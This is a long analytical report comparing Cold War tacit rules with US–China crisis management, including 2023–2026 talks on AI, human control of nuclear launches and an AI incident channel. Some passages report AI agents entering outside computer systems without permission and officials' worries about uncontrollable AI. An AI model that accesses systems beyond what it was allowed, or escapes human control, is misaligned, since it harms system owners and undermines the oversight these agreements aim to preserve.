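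Experts disagree about whether China has a different idea of crisis management. A report in Asia Times argued that China approaches military crises in a fundamentally different way and that prospects for progress are therefore dim. The political scientist Iain Johnston, in *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (2016), found that Chinese researchers more or less endorse the standard principles, although some Chinese military thinking and practice is in tension with them. Swaine relies on Johnston's summary of these principles in a chapter of *Managing Sino-American Crises* (2006), which he edited with the Chinese analyst Zhang Tuosheng. The first principles are to keep direct channels open and to send clear, specific signals.

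Johnston's finding suggests that the main obstacle is what the Chinese government does under pressure, more than what Chinese specialists believe. Jiang's refusal to take Clinton's call and China's refusal to take Austin's in 2023 both went against the first principle. Swaine thinks that Chinese decisions have probably become quicker and better coordinated since 2001, because Xi has centralised power. But officials who fear Xi may be less willing to tell him bad news or propose a concession.

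In simulations, Chinese participants have suggested three principles for handling a crisis. Neither side should try to benefit at the other's expense, each should give full notice before it acts, and neither should make long-term changes to the situation on the ground. The first closely resembles a promise that Nixon and Brezhnev made in 1972 and interpreted differently. The third is more useful because outsiders could check whether a government was following it, at least if the two sides agreed on what the situation had been beforehand.

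### The channels at the end of 2026

Military contacts had improved by December 2026, but a new agreement on crisis communication was still unfinished. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, agreed in Malaysia in autumn 2025 to set up military channels, according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. Hegseth accompanied President Donald Trump to Beijing in May 2026. Around the beginning of September, Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, met in Canada with General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command covers the Taiwan Strait. It was the first such meeting between commanders in two years.

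When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Their working group on the subject, which first met in 2020, held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

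Washington was now moving more slowly than Beijing, according to sources quoted in World Journal's *美中磋商軍事備忘錄 討論台海、核武應對 卻因這原因進展緩慢*. They said that Beijing wanted to finish the memorandum, but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed over what it should cover and how closely to cooperate with China. The article also cited analysts who thought the existing working groups could handle close encounters between ships or planes but were too junior for a nuclear crisis or a serious crisis over Taiwan.

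In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) still described the memorandum as work in progress. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, was describing the American aim as "strategic stability" with China, and Trump was about to meet Xi for the fourth time that year. Friendlier relations explain much of the progress on military channels. Beijing has cut such channels before when relations soured, and nothing yet shows that it would keep them open in the next crisis over Taiwan.

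### Weak rules and real restraint

Zhou argues that reducing risk may be harder for the United States and China than it was for Washington and Moscow, because the Cold War rivals had clearly defined spheres of influence. The argument fits Taiwan especially well, since Beijing considers the island its own territory while many in Washington see support for it as a test of American promises to allies in Asia. The United States could stay out of Hungary by doing nothing, but to stay out of Taiwan it would have to end arms sales and naval patrols that it already carries out.

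Yet the two sides have not fought since 1995, which suggests that they do observe some limits. American reconnaissance planes fly outside China's territorial airspace, and Chinese fighters intercept them without shooting. Soviet pilots shot down many American planes in similar places in the 1950s before adopting much the same practice. The American flights and Chinese interceptions continued in the same way after the 2001 collision. Beijing tolerates the flights without consenting to them, as Moscow did with reconnaissance satellites.

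Moscow became less interested in banning spy satellites once it had its own. China has also begun to watch other countries' forces from inside those countries' exclusive economic zones, and in 2014 it sent a surveillance ship to observe an American-led exercise off Hawaii. But in 2026 it was still objecting to American reconnaissance near its own coast, perhaps because American planes come close to China far more often than Chinese ships come close to the United States.

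Six crises are also too few to show that these limits are reliable. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of combat, there would still have been about a 53 per cent chance that all six ended peacefully. The collision in 2001 was an accident that neither government controlled. Introducing John Ruwitch's *Analysts Recall Plane Collision In 2001 Amid Worsening China-U.S. Relations* (2020), the radio host Ailsa Chang said that it could have grown into a bigger conflict. If the EP-3 had crashed and killed its crew, Bush would have found a letter of mutual regret much harder to justify.

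The restraint around Taiwan has lasted longer. China stopped its regular shelling of Taiwan's offshore islands in 1979 and has not invaded any territory Taiwan holds since. Taiwan has not declared formal independence, and the United States has neither recognised it as a country nor openly based combat forces there since withdrawing its garrison in 1979. In 2021 Taiwan's president confirmed that a small number of American soldiers were training troops on the island. Beijing objected, but neither Beijing nor Washington treated her announcement as the start of an American garrison.

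Some of this restraint meets the tests for a rule. The United States could recognise Taiwan at any time but does not, largely because of how it expects China to respond. China's anger over Lee's visa and Pelosi's visit also shows that it thought the Americans had broken an understanding. China's own restraint is harder to interpret, because for much of the period it could not have invaded successfully and so gave up nothing by waiting. Some of the limits are also explicit, since the two governments set out parts of their positions on Taiwan in joint communiqués in 1972, 1979 and 1982.

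China's growing strength makes past crises a less reliable guide to future ones. China now has the missiles and ships to attempt operations it could not have carried out in 1996, and its planes no longer stop at the median line of the Taiwan Strait. The coast of Taiwan's main island is still an obvious limit, but a blockade could cut off the island without crossing it. Swaine warns the US and Chinese governments against assuming that the other side knows their limits.

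## What made rules hold or fail

Writing a rule down is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to hold. Western armies stayed out of Hungary for as long as the Soviet bloc lasted, although Washington and Moscow never put that rule in writing. American and Chinese pilots have had written rules for meeting in the air since 2015, but dangerous interceptions later became much more common. Comparing these two cases with six others gives a better idea of what else a rule needs.

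| Case | Line observed | Could the rival see a breach? | Did both sides gain? | How they communicated it | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | No open US–Soviet combat, no nuclear weapons, no attacks on rear bases | Yes, though the public often could not | Yes, both avoided a wider war | Conduct, and silence about breaches | Held in public, but Soviet pilots broke it in secret |
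| Eastern Europe | No Western troops in the Soviet bloc | Yes | Mostly Moscow | Conduct and public statements | Held until the bloc collapsed |
| Berlin | The sector boundary, and Western access to West Berlin | Yes, within hours | Yes, each kept its own part of the city | Speeches, a back channel and a written agreement in 1971 | Held after 1961, with disputes over checkpoints and air corridors |
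| Cuba after 1962 | No Soviet offensive weapons, no American invasion | Usually, from photographs | Yes | Letters and private assurances | Held, with disputes in 1970 and 1979 |
| Satellites | No attacks on the rival's spy satellites in peacetime | Usually, though a malfunction could look like an attack | Yes, once both had them | Conduct, then the 1972 treaty | Held, but no war tested it |
| The sea | Safe conduct between warships and aircraft | Yes | Yes | Written code with yearly reviews | Fewer incidents, but not none |
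| 1972 Basic Principles | No seeking advantage at the other's expense | Rarely, because a breach depended on motive | No, both wanted to keep competing | Vague written declaration | Failed by October 1973 |
| US–China encounters | Safe distances and no shooting | Yes, but they dispute what counts as one | Partly, since China wants the flights to stop | Written agreements of 1998, 2014 and 2015 | No shooting, but a fatal collision and many risky interceptions |

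### Five conditions

The rules that lasted mostly met these conditions, though hardly any case met all five:

1. The line is discrete, so that a government is plainly on one side of it or the other.
2. Each side can detect the other's breaches.
3. Both sides have a roughly similar interest in the practice that the rule protects.
4. Each government controls the people who could break the rule in its name.
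5. The two sides have had time to learn from earlier crises where the limit lies.

Berlin is the best case for a discrete line, because the sector boundary was already on the map. The naval agreement of 1972 counts against the idea that rules need such a line. Moscow wanted it to specify how far apart ships and aircraft had to stay, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement therefore required captains to keep "well clear", which is a matter of degree and the kind of limit Schelling distrusted.

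It seems to have worked anyway. Pedrozo (2012) writes in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. In the autumn of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. According to the Naval Historical Foundation (2018), the historian David Winkler lists more than 300 incidents since 1972 involving the American navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies. At forty a year the total would have passed 300 in eight years, so either incidents kept falling or the two counts use different definitions. Rivals who cannot talk need clearer rules, but these officers could manage without exact distances, probably because they shared a professional idea of safe seamanship and met every year to argue about the rest.

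The best support for the condition about detection comes from satellites, which exposed the radar near Krasnoyarsk but not the secret Soviet work on biological weapons. The encounters between American and Chinese crews count against it, because rules fail there even though both crews can see and film everything that happens. One difficulty is that the two governments judge the same behavior differently. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* points out that China regards the interceptions that Washington calls unsafe as professional.

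Publicity may also make a breach harder to correct. Another article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a stamp that US Navy headquarters used for papers that only Americans and Soviets were meant to see. At one of the private yearly reviews in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the agreement and said the pilot would be punished. Commanders today are more likely to learn of an incident from social media, and a Chinese admiral is unlikely to make such an admission, according to the article. In Korea, too, the rule against open combat survived because the American public did not know about the Soviet pilots Washington had detected.

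The naval agreement is the best evidence that a shared interest matters. Pedrozo, a retired navy captain who advised on the 1998 agreement with China, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free access to the world's oceans, while American and Chinese views of the law of the sea "cannot be reconciled". When he wrote, China had no aircraft carrier in service. Its navy has grown since then, which may have given it more interest in free navigation.

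Eastern Europe counts against this condition, because Moscow kept its bloc and the West got little except the avoidance of war. That rule may have held because the interests were so unequal. Moscow was willing to fight for Hungary and Washington was not, and both knew it. George (1986), in *US-Soviet Global Rivalry*, concluded that general codes of conduct for the superpowers were unworkable and advised them to look instead at each side's relative interests in each area. Unequal interests can settle who gives way only if both governments agree on whose interest is stronger, and Washington and Beijing do not seem to agree on that over Taiwan.

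Governments' control over their own side mattered most visibly in Berlin, where Khrushchev restrained Ulbricht and Washington refused to let Clay raid East Berlin. In Cuba, however, Soviet officers shot down an American plane without Moscow's approval on 27 October 1962, and the two leaders still reached a settlement the next day. They were also lucky, so this is weak evidence that governments can do without such control.

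A government's control over its forces does not prevent breaches that the government wants. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes Admiral Paparo as saying of Chinese forces, "I believe they've been directed to be more aggressive." Governments can also use people whom an agreement does not cover. According to Pedrozo, Chinese civilian agencies carried out most of the harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009, and an agreement between navies would not have applied to those agencies.

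The Cuba understanding is the best example of how rivals learn. *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* (Mazarr, Charap and colleagues, 2021), a study by the American research organisation RAND, describes how successive Soviet probes made the limits clearer. In 1978 Moscow sent Cuba MiG-23 fighters, which came in nuclear-capable and ordinary versions. The Carter administration could not verify from photographs or assurances which version had arrived, but it accepted the planes because there were few of them, and the understanding survived.

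The Korean War is evidence against the idea that rules need time to develop, since its main limits appeared within months, when the two powers had little experience of crises beyond the Berlin blockade. Time doesn't guarantee learning either. After three decades of crises with China, American policymakers remain "gravely underprepared" for the next one, according to a summary of Mazarr in *U.S.–China Relations in the Tank*.

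### When writing a rule down helped

Writing rules down helped most when the text recorded what both sides already did or specified acts that both could check. The Berlin agreement of 1971 and the satellite clauses of 1972 mostly confirmed existing practice. The naval code changed practice, but officers could check whether the other side was following it.

The Basic Principles had neither advantage. The political scientist Eric Grynaviski, cited by Mazarr and colleagues, found that each government wrongly believed the other shared its understanding of the text. This mistake made the agreement easier to sign but caused more resentment when the Soviet Union carried Cuban troops to Angola in 1975.

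Mazarr and colleagues found that narrow agreements did better, including the treaties that kept weapons out of Antarctica and nuclear weapons off the seabed. But neither power had much at stake in those places, so the treaties might have held even with looser wording. Laos was a harder test. Both powers agreed in 1962 that it would be neutral, but soon both were secretly supporting opposite sides in its civil war. Mazarr and colleagues still count the agreement as a partial success, because it kept the competition from becoming too provocative.

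Putting some bargains in writing could also have wrecked them. Kennedy could promise to remove the missiles from Turkey only because he did not have to sign anything, and neither government could have written down a rule that let disguised Soviet pilots fight Americans.

The people who run an agreement matter as well as its wording. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes part of the naval agreement's success to having naval officers manage it instead of career diplomats. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the officers' reviews continued in the early 1980s while the two governments suspended all other military contacts. The one notable delay was in 1985, when Washington postponed the meeting for six months after the murder of an American officer in East Germany.

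China, by contrast, has repeatedly cut off talks with the American military. The same article suggests the reason is that defence ministries signed the Chinese accords, while the signatories in 1972 acted for their whole governments. That cannot be the full explanation, because Jiang himself put off Clinton's call in 1999. Soviet and American officers probably kept meeting because both navies found the meetings useful, whatever the state of relations.

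### RAND's study of rivalries

The five conditions concern single rules, but Mazarr and colleagues asked what keeps a whole rivalry stable. They called a rivalry stable if both sides accept much of the existing order and the relationship recovers from shocks. They drew 21 factors from earlier research: eight policies (such as restraining allies and following shared rules), eight circumstances (such as the military balance), and five perceptions. They looked for statistical patterns in rivalries since 1816 and then studied three in detail: Britain and Germany before 1914, China and the Soviet Union from 1950, and the Cold War.

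No factor reliably predicted which rivalries would lead to war. In the cases examined in detail, the most dangerous development was a government's belief that its rival meant to destroy it or its political system. Britain came to see the German naval programme this way in 1901 and 1902. Their rivalry became unstable even though the two governments understood each other fairly well and accepted each other as legitimate. China's desire for higher status was the main source of trouble between China and the Soviet Union. Fear of nuclear annihilation did most to keep the Cold War rivalry stable.

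These findings partly support the five conditions, since the study also stresses narrow rules, mutual understanding and control over allies. But fear for survival and desire for status are not among the five conditions, which help to explain whether a rule lasts once two governments want one. Britain and Germany could have had an excellent code for encounters between warships and still gone to war in 1914.

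Experts also disagree about whether to give China more status. Pedrozo opposed a naval agreement with China partly because it would treat China's navy as an equal and raise its prestige. Mazarr and colleagues at RAND recommend offering rivals more status in return for arrangements that serve American interests. The Soviet example favours the RAND view. By Pedrozo's own account, the 1972 agreement raised the Soviet navy's prestige, which probably gave Soviet admirals another reason to keep it.

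The study judged that by 2019 most policies on both sides were destabilising the US–China rivalry or threatened to, and that the rules between the two countries were still "incomplete and immature". It counted nuclear weapons and trade among the stabilising influences. Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump’s Beijing Visit* (June 2026) gives nuclear deterrence a narrower role, saying that it protects against full-scale war but is not the main restraint on everyday competition. The two views are compatible, because Mazarr and colleagues also doubted that the nuclear balance would deter lesser attacks, such as cyberattacks. RAND's newer report, *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), called for a modus vivendi between the two countries, according to The Japan Times (2025), but it is now marked as withdrawn for further review and so cannot be used to update the earlier findings.

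### The limits of eight cases

The table has only eight cases, but five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations. Seven of the cases come from a single rivalry and are not independent. Kennedy and Khrushchev handled both Berlin and Cuba, and Nixon and Brezhnev's May 1972 summit produced the satellite clauses, the naval code and the Basic Principles. If those leaders were unusually cautious, several rules would have held for that reason, whichever of the five conditions the rules met.

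The choice of cases also favours rules that worked. The American and Soviet governments avoided open war, and historians have studied how they did it. The table leaves out rivals whose limits failed and who went to war, although such cases are not rare. The U.S. Army War College reports that rivals accounted for 77 per cent of wars between 1816 and 1999, and for 91 per cent of those after 1945. These figures show that most wars involve rivals, but they don't measure how often rivals fight. RAND's choice of cases raises a similar problem. Mazarr and colleagues also researched the rivalry between Britain and the United States, which ended in friendship, and the one between China and Japan, which ended in a major war. They left both out of the detailed comparison because they considered them too unusual and thought they offered no distinct lessons.

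Explaining behavior by unspoken rules can also be circular. If we infer a rule from the fact that Soviet troops stayed out of West Berlin, we cannot then use the rule to explain why they stayed out. To avoid this, we need separate evidence of what each government expected. We have it for Cuba, in what Vorontsov told Kissinger in 1970, but much less of it for Eastern Europe. RAND's definition of stability has a related weakness, because nobody can be sure that a rivalry will recover from shocks until it has done so. RAND acknowledges that its study's method cannot establish general causes.

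Hindsight also affects the table's entries, because it is easy to decide that two governments shared an interest once their rule has lasted for decades. A forecast is better evidence. In 2012 Pedrozo predicted that a naval agreement between the United States and China would bring marginal benefits at best, because the two countries disagreed about the law and China relied on civilian vessels. They signed a similar set of rules two years later, and by 2023 the Pentagon was reporting a surge in risky interceptions. His forecast looks good, but relations over Taiwan had also worsened by then, and that alone might have caused the surge.

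## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had publicly agreed on three things about AI: humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. An American official also described a wider agreement on military decisions, but the evidence for it is mainly a television interview.

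### From Woodside to Geneva

In November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. Their governments decided to hold official talks on AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The Los Angeles Times later reported that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious there about creating an emergency line for AI.

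The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* that both sides publicly called the meeting "constructive". But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control, while the Chinese treated this as an academic worry and turned to American export controls. Beijing regarded those controls as an attempt to hold China back.

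According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the White House and the State Department led a US team of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

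Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match the full range of human abilities, so the danger of losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was so uninterested. He thinks it had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. If he is right, China's apparent indifference in Geneva may have been partly a bargaining position. But both men were on the American side, and Chinese participants might explain the meeting differently.

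China indicated in an August 2024 press release that there would be a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). No second round took place under Biden. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found them uninterested. In early September 2026, the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

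### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans, not AI, would make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, quoted in CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, called this the first nuclear agreement of any kind between the two countries.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the leaders affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under that wording, an AI system could still interpret radar warnings or recommend targets, as long as a person gave the order. The Los Angeles Times therefore overstates the agreement when it describes it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

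The promise is weak evidence of restraint, because neither government is likely to have wanted a machine to decide when to start a nuclear war anyway. The leaders also announced no way to check compliance, and an outsider can't photograph how a government makes such a decision. The promise has still been a useful starting point. Chinese and American experts have used the Lima "consensus" as a basis for unofficial discussions of AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*.

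### The Beijing summit

The Trump administration became more interested in talking in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled its AI model Mythos. Officials and people in the industry saw Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that May. One senior official said the White House wanted a channel but had not decided how formal it should be.

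Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said at the time that there was still "almost no support" among policymakers in Washington for formal talks with China on governing AI. Many believed that the first country to build the most powerful AI would win everything, so they wanted to develop AI faster.

On 19 May, a few days after the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date or agenda. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who expected the first meeting to take up only basic questions, such as which models count as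 frontier AI.

### The September agreement

That meeting took place alongside trade negotiations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. According to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up the AI dialogue within their existing trade talks and held its first session.

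Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards both governments published the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the White House and the Chinese State Council. Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange by or in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

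The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where the State Council wrote "AI". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the new term. Beijing did not confirm this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". For now the difference is probably harmless, because Trump uses the term for AI in general. If American officials started using it only for the most advanced systems, the two sides could disagree about which incidents the channel covered.

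Bessent and He are well placed to lead the dialogue because they are senior and already meet regularly, whereas the Geneva channel and the State Department post behind it did not continue after the change of president. But with them in charge, a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Bessent said it could lead to procedures for handling uncontrollable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) and terrorists or criminals who use AI to get cyber or biological weapons. Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, in which Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

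### What counts as an incident

Neither government has publicly explained in detail what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident could mean a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash.

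Experts gave VOA different answers. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

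A trigger like Triolo's would give earlier warning, because an agent may break into a system long before it does any damage. But it would also produce more reports, and each could show a rival what an American or Chinese model can do and how its safeguards failed. Waiting for serious harm would protect more secrets, but by then the injured government might have decided it was under attack.

This danger is plausible, since AI agents from American laboratories entered outside computer systems without permission in 2026. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack. A scholar at Tsinghua University, quoted by AI Safety in China, gave a similar warning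 about malfunctions. A channel would let Washington say quickly that an intrusion was an accident, but a government that had ordered an attack might say the same thing.

### Who answers, and what they would know

The published texts don't name an office at either end of the channel. Triolo thinks it would need technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. These suggestions are compatible if technical staff take the first call and can alert the leaders. The 1963 hotline, by contrast, carried messages between leaders who already knew what they wanted to discuss.

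Even a well-staffed office might not hear about an AI incident. A government usually knows when its own pilot has collided with another aircraft, but the first people to notice a misbehaving AI agent may be employees of the company that built it. Triolo therefore says that each country first needs rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Without reporting rules, a company that feared lawsuits or embarrassment could delay telling its government, and officials might honestly deny an incident that had happened.

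Beijing has also suspended military channels when relations soured. Triolo thinks an AI incident channel could still be useful in a tense period, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an AI crisis.

### Military decisions and the Shenzhen meeting

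Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command.

In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said AI should not act by itself in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he phrased it as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

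The broader version, a rule about any military decision, would cover a defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than a person could react. The narrower version, a rule about launching major operations, would not cover that gun or most of what a drone might do once a human had ordered an attack. The word "involved" is vague, since it could mean choosing each target or approving a plan the day before. Either version would cover more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

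The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent safety risks and keep AI always under human control. Reuters' summary of that account, in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), does not mention military decisions. Xi had used similar language about human control at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), so the Shenzhen account does not confirm that he accepted anything new there, though it does not contradict Bessent either.

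An American account of the talks might have settled the question, but Washington had not published one when Bloomberg reported on them in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He did not explain what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported that he opposed worldwide rules. In late November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

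The leaders did issue a joint text on another subject in Shenzhen, declaring with Russian president Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi told each other about military AI may be accurate, but until Beijing repeats it, Chinese officials can say that Xi promised only human control in general.

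### The chip restrictions

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met.

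China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. An obvious way for Beijing to retaliate was to resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its suspension of that ban was due to expire later that month. Yet the talks in Shenzhen went on, and the Chinese account did not mention chips. Xi said only that the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve immediately and keep them from escalating.

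In Geneva, Chinese officials had used a meeting about AI risk to complain about export controls. Their restraint in Shenzhen could mean that Beijing now takes the risks more seriously. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, offers a simpler explanation. She told Bloomberg that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls, so Beijing had a strong reason to keep him friendly. Agreeing with him about AI safety would have helped, whatever Chinese officials thought of the danger.

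Bessent said competition over AI had nothing to do with the agreement on military decisions. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two policies can coexist, as arms control and an arms race did in the 1970s, but the same officials are running both. Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, and his department helped draft the chip restrictions. He Lifeng leads the dialogue for China and also handles the trade dispute.

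Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce lapses, Beijing will have to decide whether to keep talking about AI with the same US officials it is opposing in a trade dispute.

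## Which Cold War mechanisms could carry over to AI

Washington and Beijing have agreed to very little about AI in writing, so most limits on their competition would have to be unspoken, at least at first. Six Cold War practices have plausible counterparts in AI: stopping at obvious lines, sparing the bases behind the fighting, tolerating observation, staying out of the rival's sphere of influence, keeping quiet about breaches, and learning from crises. Of these, tolerating observation carries over best, and staying out of the rival's sphere carries over worst.

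### Whether the comparison is fair

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and no disaster like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face a shared danger.

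Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because we can learn as much from failures as from successes. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study she reviews, concluded that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Beijing would probably see a proposal that froze the American lead in AI in much the same way. But AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that can make a copied rule useless, so Hatz's argument is a better reason to take warnings from the Cold War than to copy its mechanisms.

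*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces the phrase "AI cold war" to a 2018 magazine article and reviews 62 academic publications on the idea. Critics in this literature argue that the phrase exaggerates Chinese abilities, much as American officials once overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles. They also think it helps technology companies resist regulation and win government money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies promoting the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

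The claim about Chinese weakness looks doubtful now that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that He and Heeks themselves discuss, has matched some leading American ones in early 2025. A story also isn't false just because a company has an interest in it. But Cold War language may encourage each government to arm in response to the other, and Beijing officially rejects talk of a new cold war, so a proposal with that label would start at a disadvantage there.

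The five conditions that helped Cold War rules last are a rough test for their AI counterparts. The table leaves out learning from crises because it is one of these conditions.

| Possible rule | Is the line discrete? | Could a rival see a breach? | Would both sides gain? | Do governments control the people involved? | Have they had time to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear launches | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Some, from nuclear history |
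| A cap on training computation | Only as a round number | Partly, from chips and power | Doubtful while one side is ahead | Only through rules for companies | No |
| No AI building its successor unaided | No | No | Yes, if both fear losing control | Only through rules for companies | No |
| No attacks on data centres | Yes for bombs, no for hacking | Usually for bombs, often not for hacking | Yes, unless one fears a decisive lead | Mostly | No |
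| Tolerated observation | Yes, if it stays outside the site | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes, from decades of satellites |
| Spheres of influence | No | Rarely | No | No, third countries choose | No |
| Public silence about incidents | Yes | Yes, once the news is out | Yes, if the rival gets a private warning | Poorly | Little |

### Lines that both could see

The promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons draws the sort of line Schelling favoured, because a machine's decision differs in kind from a person's. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, is pessimistic about most cooperation with China but recommends diplomacy on AI in nuclear command.

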